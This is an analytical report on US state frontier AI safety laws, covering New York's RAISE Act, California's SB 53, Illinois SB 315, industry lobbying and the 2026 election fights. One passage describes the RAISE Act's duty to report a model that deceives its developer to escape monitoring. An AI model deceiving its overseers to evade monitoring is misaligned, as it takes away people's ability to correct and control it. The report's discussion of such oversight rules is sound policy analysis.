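### The audit was gone before the vote

Accounts differ on when New York dropped the audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly audit among the duties in the law Hochul signed. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the state "initially passed" an audit requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence.

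Both are wrong about the text. The version the legislature passed, also published by the New York State Senate, contains no audit requirement. The bill's sponsors amended it on 3 June and 9 June 2025, and it passed on 12 June, according to the legislative database Open States. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), published the following week, confirms that recent amendments had removed the audits and the whistleblower protections. Bores's office thought existing labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower section would have protected.

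So Hochul did not remove the audit. Industry may still have influenced its removal, since developers had concerns about the cost and usefulness of audits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had also circulated a memo against the bill before the vote, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill. His party-by-party counts add up to votes of 119 to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate. With margins that large, the sponsors probably didn't need to drop the audit to pass the bill, though they may have wanted to make it easier for Hochul to sign.

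### Hochul's redline

The bill reached Hochul on 9 December, six months after it passed. MultiState reports that Hochul has sought chapter amendments to about one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any of her predecessors. No law forces legislators to pass an amendment they have promised, but no legislature has yet broken such a promise.

Hochul's staff returned the bill with its entire text crossed out and replaced almost word for word with California's SB 53. Lapowsky was the first to report this redline, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* and Dayen in The American Prospect gave similar accounts. All three relied on unnamed people who had seen the document, possibly the same people, but the final law fits their description well.

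Legislators had about ten days to negotiate. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the talks seemed to reach a stalemate before Hochul conceded some points. She signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026.

| | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed, June 2025 | Redline, December 2025 (as reported) | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
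| Who has full duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as redline |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None reported | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
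| What triggers a report | Evidence of increased risk | Same, or actual critical harm | Actual harm | Actual harm, with one main exception |
| Maximum fine | 5% of computing costs, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Not reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

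The legislature had already cut the maximum fine for some developers before Hochul's amendments. For a first violation, its June amendments lowered the maximum from $50 million to $10 million for a developer that had spent $1 billion on training, but raised it from $5 million to $10 million for one that had spent $100 million. Hochul's amendments then reduced the maximum to $1 million for both.

### What the final law lost

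The biggest loss was the ban on releasing dangerous models. Under the June text, a company whose own tests revealed an unreasonable risk of critical harm could not release the model. Under the final law, the company has to publish a summary of its tests and follow its safety framework, but it can release the model if the framework allows.

The chapter amendment, published by the New York State Senate, also changed the definition of a reportable incident. Under the June text, a company had to report the theft of model weights or a serious failure of its controls if the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk. Under the amendment, theft or loss of control counts only if someone is hurt or killed. A company must still report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, even if no one is hurt, if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and materially increases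 catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The San Francisco Public Press therefore slightly overstates the change when it calls it the end of the law's preventive power.

The June text would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours. The final text, like SB 53, would probably have required a report only if a model had deceived OpenAI in this way.

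The final law replaced the training-cost test with a revenue test, which exempted companies with large models but small sales from its main duties. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, which is thought to be training large models without yet earning revenue. Such a company still has to publish basic facts about its models and report incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so. The final law also omits distilled models, which are trained to imitate larger ones. Legislators had originally included them partly to cover Chinese companies such as DeepSeek.

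Some changes broadened the law. The June text set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, while the final law covers the risk of an incident with more than 50. The final law also covers developers whose models take more than 10^26 operations but less than $100 million to train, though most of them would have only the basic duties.

### Three explanations of the rewrite

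One explanation is lobbying. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 to lobby in Albany and around the state in 2025. It also spent over $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads against the act appeared more than six million times, according to Transformer. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked Hochul for a veto, and the AI Alliance ran its own campaign. In the week of the redline, Leading the Future ran an ad about the act attacking Bores, who was running for Congress.

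Gounardes told the Public Press that he and his colleagues "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. His account is better evidence of how the campaign affected legislators than of how it affected Hochul. She had raised money from both sides. Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, and the local trade group Tech:NYC held fundraisers for her, and a fundraiser that Bores co-hosted brought in nearly $250,000. Her spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions.

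Lapowsky's sources said the redline went further than Tech:NYC had wanted, because the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to that of California's SB 53. But Dayen cites a Tech:NYC representative who told The New York Times that the group wanted the act to look more like SB 53. Both can be true if the group wanted most, but not all, of the California text. The sources' claim is weak evidence, because they disliked the redline and Tech:NYC declined to comment. If they were right, Hochul was not simply following Tech:NYC's instructions. She may have been responding to others, since Axios reported that AI companies and startups were also asking her to follow SB 53 more closely.

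A second explanation is that Hochul wanted to match California. Gounardes confirmed that her office insisted on California's approach. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". SB 53 gave her an alternative that another Democratic governor had already signed. It was not yet in its final form when New York's legislature passed its bill in June, so she could not have copied it if she had acted that summer.

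This explanation overlaps with the first, because companies were asking for the same text. The fines help a little to tell the two apart. A company can comply with two states' laws equally easily whether the fines are $1 million or $10 million, so a wish to spare companies conflicting rules doesn't explain the cut, which could have come from copying SB 53 wholesale or from a wish to please the industry. Hochul also gave way on the reporting deadline, which made the two states' rules differ, but not on the release ban, so uniformity can't have been her only concern.

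Federal pressure is the third explanation. In the week of the redline, Trump announced that he would sign an order against state AI laws, and the National Law Review notes that Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after he signed the order. Some people had suggested SB 53 as a model for a national standard, which might have made a copy of it look safer. But Hochul did not publicly give this reason. When she signed, she contrasted her concern about AI's harms with what she called the federal government's indifference. Trump had also threatened state laws in general, so copying California's offered little protection.

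Industry pressure probably explains much of why Hochul wanted a lighter law, and SB 53 explains the form that law took. Federal pressure may have added some urgency. Safety advocates had sponsored SB 53 as a first step, but Hochul used it to weaken a stricter bill. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that a law "always meant to be a floor" had suddenly become the ceiling.

### What a second law adds

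California's SB 53 already applied to the same companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that the two laws have the same scope apart from a few qualifiers. Their requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports are also identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company that complies with SB 53 will therefore have little new to write for New York.

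One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between "signing this bill and a veto". That was a fair description of the redline, whose main addition to California's law would have been enforcement by New York's attorney general. A second enforcer would matter if California's attorney general chose not to act or California weakened its law. But New York's attorney general can seek only modest fines, and the final law dropped the June text's express power to seek an injunction.

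The source was speaking before legislators had won anything back. The final law goes beyond California's in several ways:

- Companies have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, starting when they have good reason to believe that one has occurred.
- Repeat violations can cost $3 million each.
- Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew their registration every two years and pay the office's costs. Privately held developers must also name anyone who owns 5% or more of the company.
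- The office can write rules, including rules that require companies to report or publish more information.

The 72-hour deadline was in the bill from the start, but Mowshowitz notes that 72 hours is the common standard for reporting cybersecurity breaches, so Bores would not have needed a safety group to suggest it.

The power to write rules probably matters more than the rest. Unlike California's officials, New York's office could ask companies for early warnings of danger without a new law, which might restore part of what Gounardes lost in December. The law's rulemaking clause does not mention bans or audits, so the office would have a much weaker case for imposing either.

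New York's version is therefore better than a veto would have been, but how much better depends on how officials use it after it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new office reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints. Its officials may be reluctant to demand much more than California does while Hochul, who insisted on California's text, is governor.

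## How the California text spread to other states

By early 2026 California had a frontier AI law, New York had agreed to copy most of it, and legislators in six other states had bills on the same subject. Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and restored the outside audits that California and New York had dropped.

### How rare these bills are

State legislatures write many AI bills but very few about catastrophic risk. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a Future of Privacy Forum study, tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect companies building or using AI. Frontier and foundation models were the subject of 2.9% of these bills, compared with 11.7% for automated decisions about people, 10.9% for generative AI and 9.6% for employment. Another 5.4% were in a separate "AI Safety" category, and some of those may also concern catastrophic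 risk.

The percentages seem to be shares of category labels rather than of bills, because the smallest is 0.4% and one bill out of 210 would be 0.5%. A total of about 240 labels would fit the figures, and the frontier share would then be about seven bills. Including everything labelled "AI Safety" would raise that to at most 20 bills, just under one in ten.

Safety advocates prompted at least some of those seven bills too. Gluck and colleagues describe the 2025 California and New York bills as building on SB 1047, which advocates had sponsored. Without advocates, the states would probably have produced almost no frontier bills that year.

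The count is a limited baseline, partly because it predates the 2026 alarm over Mythos. Frontier bills may also be rare because one state's law already applies to most of the few companies involved, so a second state gains little by acting. Though rare, two of the roughly seven frontier bills, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, passed their legislatures, compared with about 9% of all bills in the study.

### Copies and additions

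Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, call the spread of California's text a "Sacramento effect" and describe what each state's bill added:

- Massachusetts S. 2630 reproduces California's text.
- Illinois SB 3312 and HB 4799 add an exemption that keeps incident reports out of public records requests.
- Nebraska LB1083, Tennessee HB 1898 and Utah H.B. 286 add duties to protect children, such as publishing a child-protection plan.
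- Illinois SB 3261 adds both child protection and an outside auditor.
- Michigan H.B. 4668 is closer to the original RAISE Act than to California's law, and also requires an outside auditor.

Connecticut put its frontier rules into a broader AI bill instead.

In July, Illinois became the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), so none of the bills in the other five states had become such a law by then. The bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah very probably died, since those legislatures usually finish by May. The outcome is less certain in Massachusetts and Michigan, which have longer sessions.

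SB 53 has no child-protection plan, yet bills in four states added one to a frontier law in the same session. The bills probably drew on a shared draft, which could have come from an advocacy group or a company. Four legislators could also have had the same idea separately, since child safety was popular everywhere.

### Sixteen days in Illinois

SB 315 began in January 2025 as an apparent placeholder titled only "Business-Tech". According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), it sat idle from April 2025 until May 2026. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the first amendment on 11 May. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May. The House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, 16 days after she filed the amendment, whereas California's legislature had spent about eight months on SB 53.

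All five opponents were Republican senators, but the Republican leaders of both chambers, John Curran and Tony McCombie, became co-sponsors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July. According to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*, he said Congress and the president had not acted because many of them were "captive to special interests".

The Senate amended the bill four times, and the House did not change it. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, reports that the amendments followed requests from Secure AI Project, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Senate Republicans. The amendments set qualifications for auditors, protected companies' confidential material, moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028, and required large developers to register and pay fees. They also made clear that the bill gave private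 citizens no new right to sue.

Schweikert does not match each change to the group that wanted it. Curran probably prompted the rules on auditors, because he had complained on 13 May that nothing would stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor. Anthropic would have had an obvious interest in protecting confidential material. Curran's complaint also means the audits were already in the bill when Edly-Allen announced it that day, so the later requests only refined them.

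The last amendment, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), came on the day of the Senate vote. It deletes two sentences about who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. Trade associations had asked California for clearer limits on this point, so the deletion probably disappointed part of the industry.

### What the auditors will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result. It must give the auditor all the material reasonably needed, including unredacted documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises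 and take no copies.

The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks and public reports. Those rules require a company to follow its own framework, so an audit can reveal that it hasn't, but the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough. California's short-lived audit requirement of July 2025 had the same limit.

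The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The act also lets the company redact the copy it gives state officials, so they may see little more than the public does. An unfavourable report carries no penalty in itself. But failing to follow a framework is a violation, so the attorney general could use the auditor's findings to seek a fine.

The duties begin in stages:

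- 1 January 2027: large developers must have a disclosure statement on file to operate in Illinois. Incident reporting, reports on new models and whistleblower protection also start.
- 1 January 2028: large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and the yearly audits begin. A company that becomes large later has 90 days before the audit rule applies.
- 1 January 2029: the emergency management agency's first yearly report on incidents is due.

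| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; amendment March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Full duties | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
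| Outside audits | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff who handle safety risks | None in this law | Staff who handle safety risks |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Yearly |

Illinois combined California's definitions with New York's reporting deadline, fines and registration. The section on registration refers three times to "the owner", a term the act never defines, which suggests that the drafters copied the passage from another text.

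All three laws let a company comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), only Illinois requires that standard to include audits at least as strict as its own. A company that followed a federal law without audits would therefore still have to comply with the Illinois law, unless Congress also overrode it.

### OpenAI changes its position

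OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, the company published a letter asking California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (OpenAI, 2025).

The same two options appeared in Illinois SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass-casualty disasters. The text, published by the Illinois General Assembly, closely resembles OpenAI's request, though that doesn't prove OpenAI wrote it. OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported SB 3261, the bill with an outside auditor. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass because it was so weak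 on corporate liability.

About a month later, OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315. ClawdBytes' *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* (2026), apparently a digest of a WIRED report, reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the company's earlier blanket support for SB 3444 an oversight. That explanation is weak, and a company has reason to prefer it to admitting a retreat.

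OpenAI got much less from SB 315 than it would have from SB 3444. SB 315 contains no liability shield, leaves people's rights under other laws untouched and does not accept the European code as a substitute. OpenAI may have decided that similar laws in three large states were worth more than a bill that was likely to fail. Criticism of SB 3444 may also have made SB 315 more attractive. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* describes the company as pursuing similar laws state by state. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", meaning that the states would set a national standard before Congress did.

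### Why the text spread

Companies' preference for a single text explains much of the spread. Schweikert writes that Illinois lawmakers sought a "de facto" national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists". Jeremy Kudon runs the American Innovators Network, which had advertised against the RAISE Act. He complained that the audits broke a principle "we set out at the very beginning", that three states would follow the same framework in the first year of such laws. His group had apparently come to accept California's text, provided that nobody added to it.

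Illinois legislators also had their own reasons to copy the earlier laws. Two governors had already signed similar bills, so a long fight was unlikely. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as modelled on those two laws. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told Schweikert that lawmakers had built on approaches they believed were "politically achievable". Borrowing finished text also helps explain how the bill passed in 16 days. The sponsors could expect it to matter nationally, because lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, though only about 20% of the population.

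The same safety groups worked in more than one state. Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, sent its policy director, Scott Wisor, to testify in Illinois and helped shape the amendments there. Encode says it helped pass all three laws. But MultiState thought the safety community had seemed ready to take a year off from big political battles and focus on implementing California's law. If so, the groups were responding to an opportunity in Illinois more than following a plan.

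Developers' support and the chance to copy existing laws probably mattered more to the main body of the Illinois text than advocates' lobbying there. Two such laws were already in place and leading developers were asking for a third, so legislators in a state like Illinois needed little persuading. Advocates contributed more earlier, when they sponsored the California bill that gave other states a text to copy.

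### Who deserves credit for the audits

The audit requirement needs a different explanation. Audits had failed in both earlier states, so legislators who copy only what has survived would not have included them. Companies seeking identical laws would not have wanted them either, since requiring audits in one state makes the laws differ. Trade groups fought the requirement until the end. Ninia Linero of TechNet told senators that without national standards, private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations." Kudon said audits were an expensive burden for startups, although the rule applies only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. His better argument was that more companies would pass that threshold as the industry grew.

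The law firm Cooley (2026) links the audits to a wider shift in regulation from requiring companies to describe their safeguards to requiring proof that they work. Its examples are the European Union's Digital Services Act and a South Carolina law on online design for children. California had considered a gentler version in SB 813, which passed at least one chamber in 2025 and would have let developers use certified outside audits as a defence in civil lawsuits. This trend made audits familiar, but it cannot explain why Illinois kept them, because the European law was already in force when California and New York dropped theirs.

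The audit requirement most likely came from safety advocates. SB 1047 and earlier versions of the RAISE Act and SB 53 all had one, and MultiState describes it as something advocates had pushed for without success. There is less direct evidence of who put it into SB 315. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, had already proposed audits in HB 4705. His summary, *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, describes that bill as covering both frontier models and chatbots. SB 3261, which Anthropic supported, also had an audit requirement.

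Company support best explains why the audits survived. California dropped its audit requirement amid industry opposition, but in Illinois two of the developers that would have to pay for audits testified for the bill. After it passed, Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez praised its "enforceable accountability", according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The 2028 start date gave companies time to prepare and auditors time to build expertise. The audits' narrow scope also made them easier to accept.

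Illinois would more likely than not have passed a law like California's even if no safety group had lobbied there, because it could copy the California text. That law would probably have left out the audits, though Anthropic's support for SB 3261 gave them perhaps a one-in-four chance of being included. Safety advocates therefore deserve more credit for the audits than for the rest of SB 315, but they share it with Anthropic and with OpenAI, which had backed a much weaker bill only a month earlier.

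## Whether safety campaigns strengthened their opponents

The three state laws are the advocates' best evidence of influence, but they also gave opponents a reason to organise. According to the backlash account, Politico's articles publicised the network of safety groups in 2023, and investors and companies then learned from SB 1047 what those groups wanted. They responded with a super PAC, pressure on governors and support for a federal drive against state AI laws. If this account is right, a fair estimate of the advocates' influence has to subtract the setbacks caused by opposition that would not have formed otherwise.

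### From lobbying to a super PAC

Opponents of SB 1047 used ordinary lobbying in 2024 and won when Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Leading the Future did not launch until August 2025.

Two events in between may better explain the launch. In November 2024, Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat after Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, had spent more than $40 million against him. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot donate to candidates or coordinate with them. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake claimed that Brown was leaving "thanks to our efforts". On 1 July 2025, the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws, which Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported (Fortune, 2025). Leading the Future launched eight weeks after the moratorium's defeat.

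The founding backers of the super-PAC Leading the Future include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders, was previously a spokesman for Fairshake.

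Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffatt, gave reasons that partly support the backlash account. They described "a vast force" trying to slow down AI and called their group the "counterforce". The "vast force" sounds like safety advocates, at least as their opponents see them. But they also complained of a "patchwork of regulation", which could mean any state AI law. They were also raising money, which gave them a reason to describe their opponents as powerful.

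### The order against state laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order names only one state law, Colorado's 2024 act against "algorithmic discrimination", and does not mention catastrophic risk or frontier models. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, similarly contrasted "Colorado-style ideological mandates" with protections such as child safety and transparency.

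The order still threatened the frontier laws. It directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require disclosure. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. Trump exempted child-safety laws, but not laws on catastrophic risk, from the preemption he wanted Congress to enact.

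| Task in the order | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department to form a task force that challenges state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | The department joined a suit against Colorado in April; no ruling on the law's validity by late November |
| Commerce Department to set conditions that bar states with "onerous" AI laws from some broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Guidance still missing on 30 September |
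| Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law displaces state rules on AI outputs | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July; still only a proposal in late November |
| White House advisers to recommend legislation | None | Framework published on 20 March |

Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the Colorado act on 9 April. The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on 24 April, arguing that the act violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, this was the administration's first court action against a state AI law. Colorado's attorney general then agreed to pause enforcement, and the state replaced the act in May, before any judge had ruled on it. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that the pause also covers the replacement act but does not invalidate it.

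Officials were also slow to act on the threat to withhold money. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reported in September that about $21 billion remained in the federal broadband programme, and that officials still had to specify which states could not use it because of their AI laws. Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reported that six senators from both parties and an independent pressed for the overdue guidance later that month.

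The federal drive may have helped weaken Colorado's act, which was not safety advocates' main cause. It did not stop Hochul from signing the RAISE Act eight days after the order, or Illinois from adding audits in July. *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (The News International, June 2026) reported that legislators had introduced more state AI bills than the year before. The order may have discouraged some lawmakers from proposing frontier bills, but it is impossible to know how many.

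### The race in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Manhattan district where the Democratic primary effectively decides the seat. In November 2025, before Hochul signed his bill, Leading the Future announced that it would target him (Janssen 2026, *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*). By the primary on 23 June 2026, he was the only candidate the group had opposed anywhere.

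Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, while safety-minded super PACs spent more than $19 million supporting him. Over $13 million of that support came from the network around Public First, which Anthropic indirectly funds. Another $3.3 million came from a group funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million came from a group backed by AI workers and people with links to effective altruism. With most votes counted, Micah Lasher led Bores by 39% to 35%.

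The result doesn't show that the $8 million was more effective than the safety groups' $19 million, or that neither sum mattered, because Lasher had other advantages. He had endorsements from Hochul and from Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and at least $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Bloomberg's money brings the total spent against Bores or for Lasher to at least $18 million, nearly as much as the safety groups spent.

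The two sides' spending was also connected. Larsen told Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*) that he joined in because of threats to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation. Without Leading the Future's money, Bores would therefore have lost some of the money spent for him and much of the national press coverage that the group's attacks brought him.

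Prediction markets and polls don't separate these effects either. Bores's odds on Kalshi, a prediction market, rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. But Lasher's odds also rose, from 61% to 68%, so much of the change came from other candidates losing ground. Bores was nine points behind in an April poll, and the gap was four points or less in the May polls. Much of the safety groups' money arrived late, so some of that improvement may have come before it.

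The policy stakes were smaller than the spending suggests. Lasher had supported the RAISE Act, and Brad Carson, who runs Public First, told Brown and colleagues, "We win either way." In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either AI company.

Leading the Future probably aimed mainly to frighten other politicians. A strategist for Bores told Janssen that the group wanted to show Congress that regulating AI meant "complete political destruction". Bores was an underdog and lost by four points, so his defeat is a weak example of that.

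### What the November elections add

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published with two races still uncalled. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Gage (2026) finds in *The AI Factions* that Leading the Future's network entered three competitive general-election races and lost all of them. One was the Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

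The Democrats Public First supported won, and the Republicans it supported mostly lost. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so these results seem to reflect a Democratic wave more than the group's advertising. Gage likewise cautions against crediting two newer groups for the defeats of candidates they attacked as friendly to the AI industry. All 11 of those candidates lost, but most were Republicans.

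Fairshake had a similar record. White counts wins in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Fairshake and its allies spent $64 million trying to keep Brown out of the Senate in 2026, but he won. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's model, which may never have been as powerful as its backers believed in 2025, though it could still influence politicians who feared it.

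Both AI networks also became more cautious after the New York primary. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries, more than two-fifths of it on the Bores race. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected, and Conway said he would not donate again.

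Despite these setbacks, the group could still hinder safety advocates. It finished with more than $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028. Its task is also easier than theirs, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and a group that wants no law only has to help block them.

### Opposition that would have come anyway

Companies had many reasons to enter politics that were unrelated to catastrophic risk. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) traces the concern that broad state AI laws would harm innovation to Colorado's act in 2024, the same year as SB 1047. A Texas bill introduced that December was originally similar to Colorado's act. The more than 1,000 state AI bills of 2025 and later bills to protect children from chatbots gave companies further reasons.

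The trade group CCIA fought this wider set of laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. CCIA also estimated that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI, but it shows that the industry's case for preemption went beyond a few frontier laws.

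Wealthy AI investors had a lot at stake and could use Fairshake as a model, so they would probably have founded a similar super PAC by the 2026 elections even without SB 1047. If the chance of that was three in four, which seems reasonable, the advocates should bear about a quarter of the blame for the group's existence. They probably bear no larger a share of the blame for Executive Order 14365, since Trump wanted to displace state laws generally and used Colorado's as his example.

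The advocates bear more responsibility for the choice of target. Leading the Future could have attacked a sponsor of Colorado's act or of a child-safety law, but it picked Bores, the author of a frontier law. Child-safety bills were popular with both parties, so opposing their sponsors would have been riskier. But the evidence does not clearly link the choice of Bores to SB 1047. That bill's author, Scott Wiener, was also running for Congress in 2026, and Leading the Future had not opposed him when it was spending millions against Bores. The group may have thought Bores was easier to beat.

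The effect of investors' lobbying on governors is harder to isolate, because it was only one likely reason for Hochul's redline. If investors had never mobilised against safety bills, New York might have kept more of the original text. The loss of that text is probably the largest setback traceable to a particular law.

### What the advocates gained from being attacked

The opposition also brought the advocates money and allies. Carson founded Public First to counter Leading the Future, and it says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, compared with at least $54 million for its rival. Gage counted only spending reported to the Federal Election Commission and also found that groups favouring regulation spent more, $44.4 million compared with $27.9 million. Public First helped elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's act, who will both enter the House in January.

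Much of the Public First network's money came from Anthropic, though, which made the advocates easier to attack. Jack Schlossberg, another candidate in New York, told Bores that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Advocates who rely on one developer's money will find it harder to present safety rules as a restraint on the whole industry. Anthropic barred the use of its direct gifts for elections, but few voters are likely to hear about that.

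Public opinion moved against the industry, mostly for reasons other than the safety campaigns. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and candidates campaigned on jobs and electricity as well as safety. The industry's spending may have increased this hostility by giving candidates a rich opponent to run against. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Bores calling support from the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite" for a campaign, but he had lost to a candidate whom the industry indirectly helped.

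Some officials outside the safety movement also took up its concerns. In September 2026, 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to leave state AI laws in force. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports that they also asked for mandatory safety testing and international work to prevent "uncontrollable superintelligence". Attorneys general had opposed the 2025 moratorium to protect their own powers, and continued federal efforts to override state AI laws gave them a reason to stay allied with safety groups. But their letter came two months after the Hugging Face breach, which could explain the new requests just as well.

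The backlash therefore seems to have reduced the advocates' gains but not erased them. Its clearest effects were to weaken New York's law and perhaps to keep Bores out of Congress. The federal order had not overturned any of the three frontier laws by December 2026. The advocates could still lose ground if Leading the Future's allies help block a federal law in the next Congress, or if Congress overrides the state laws as part of a deal to pass one.
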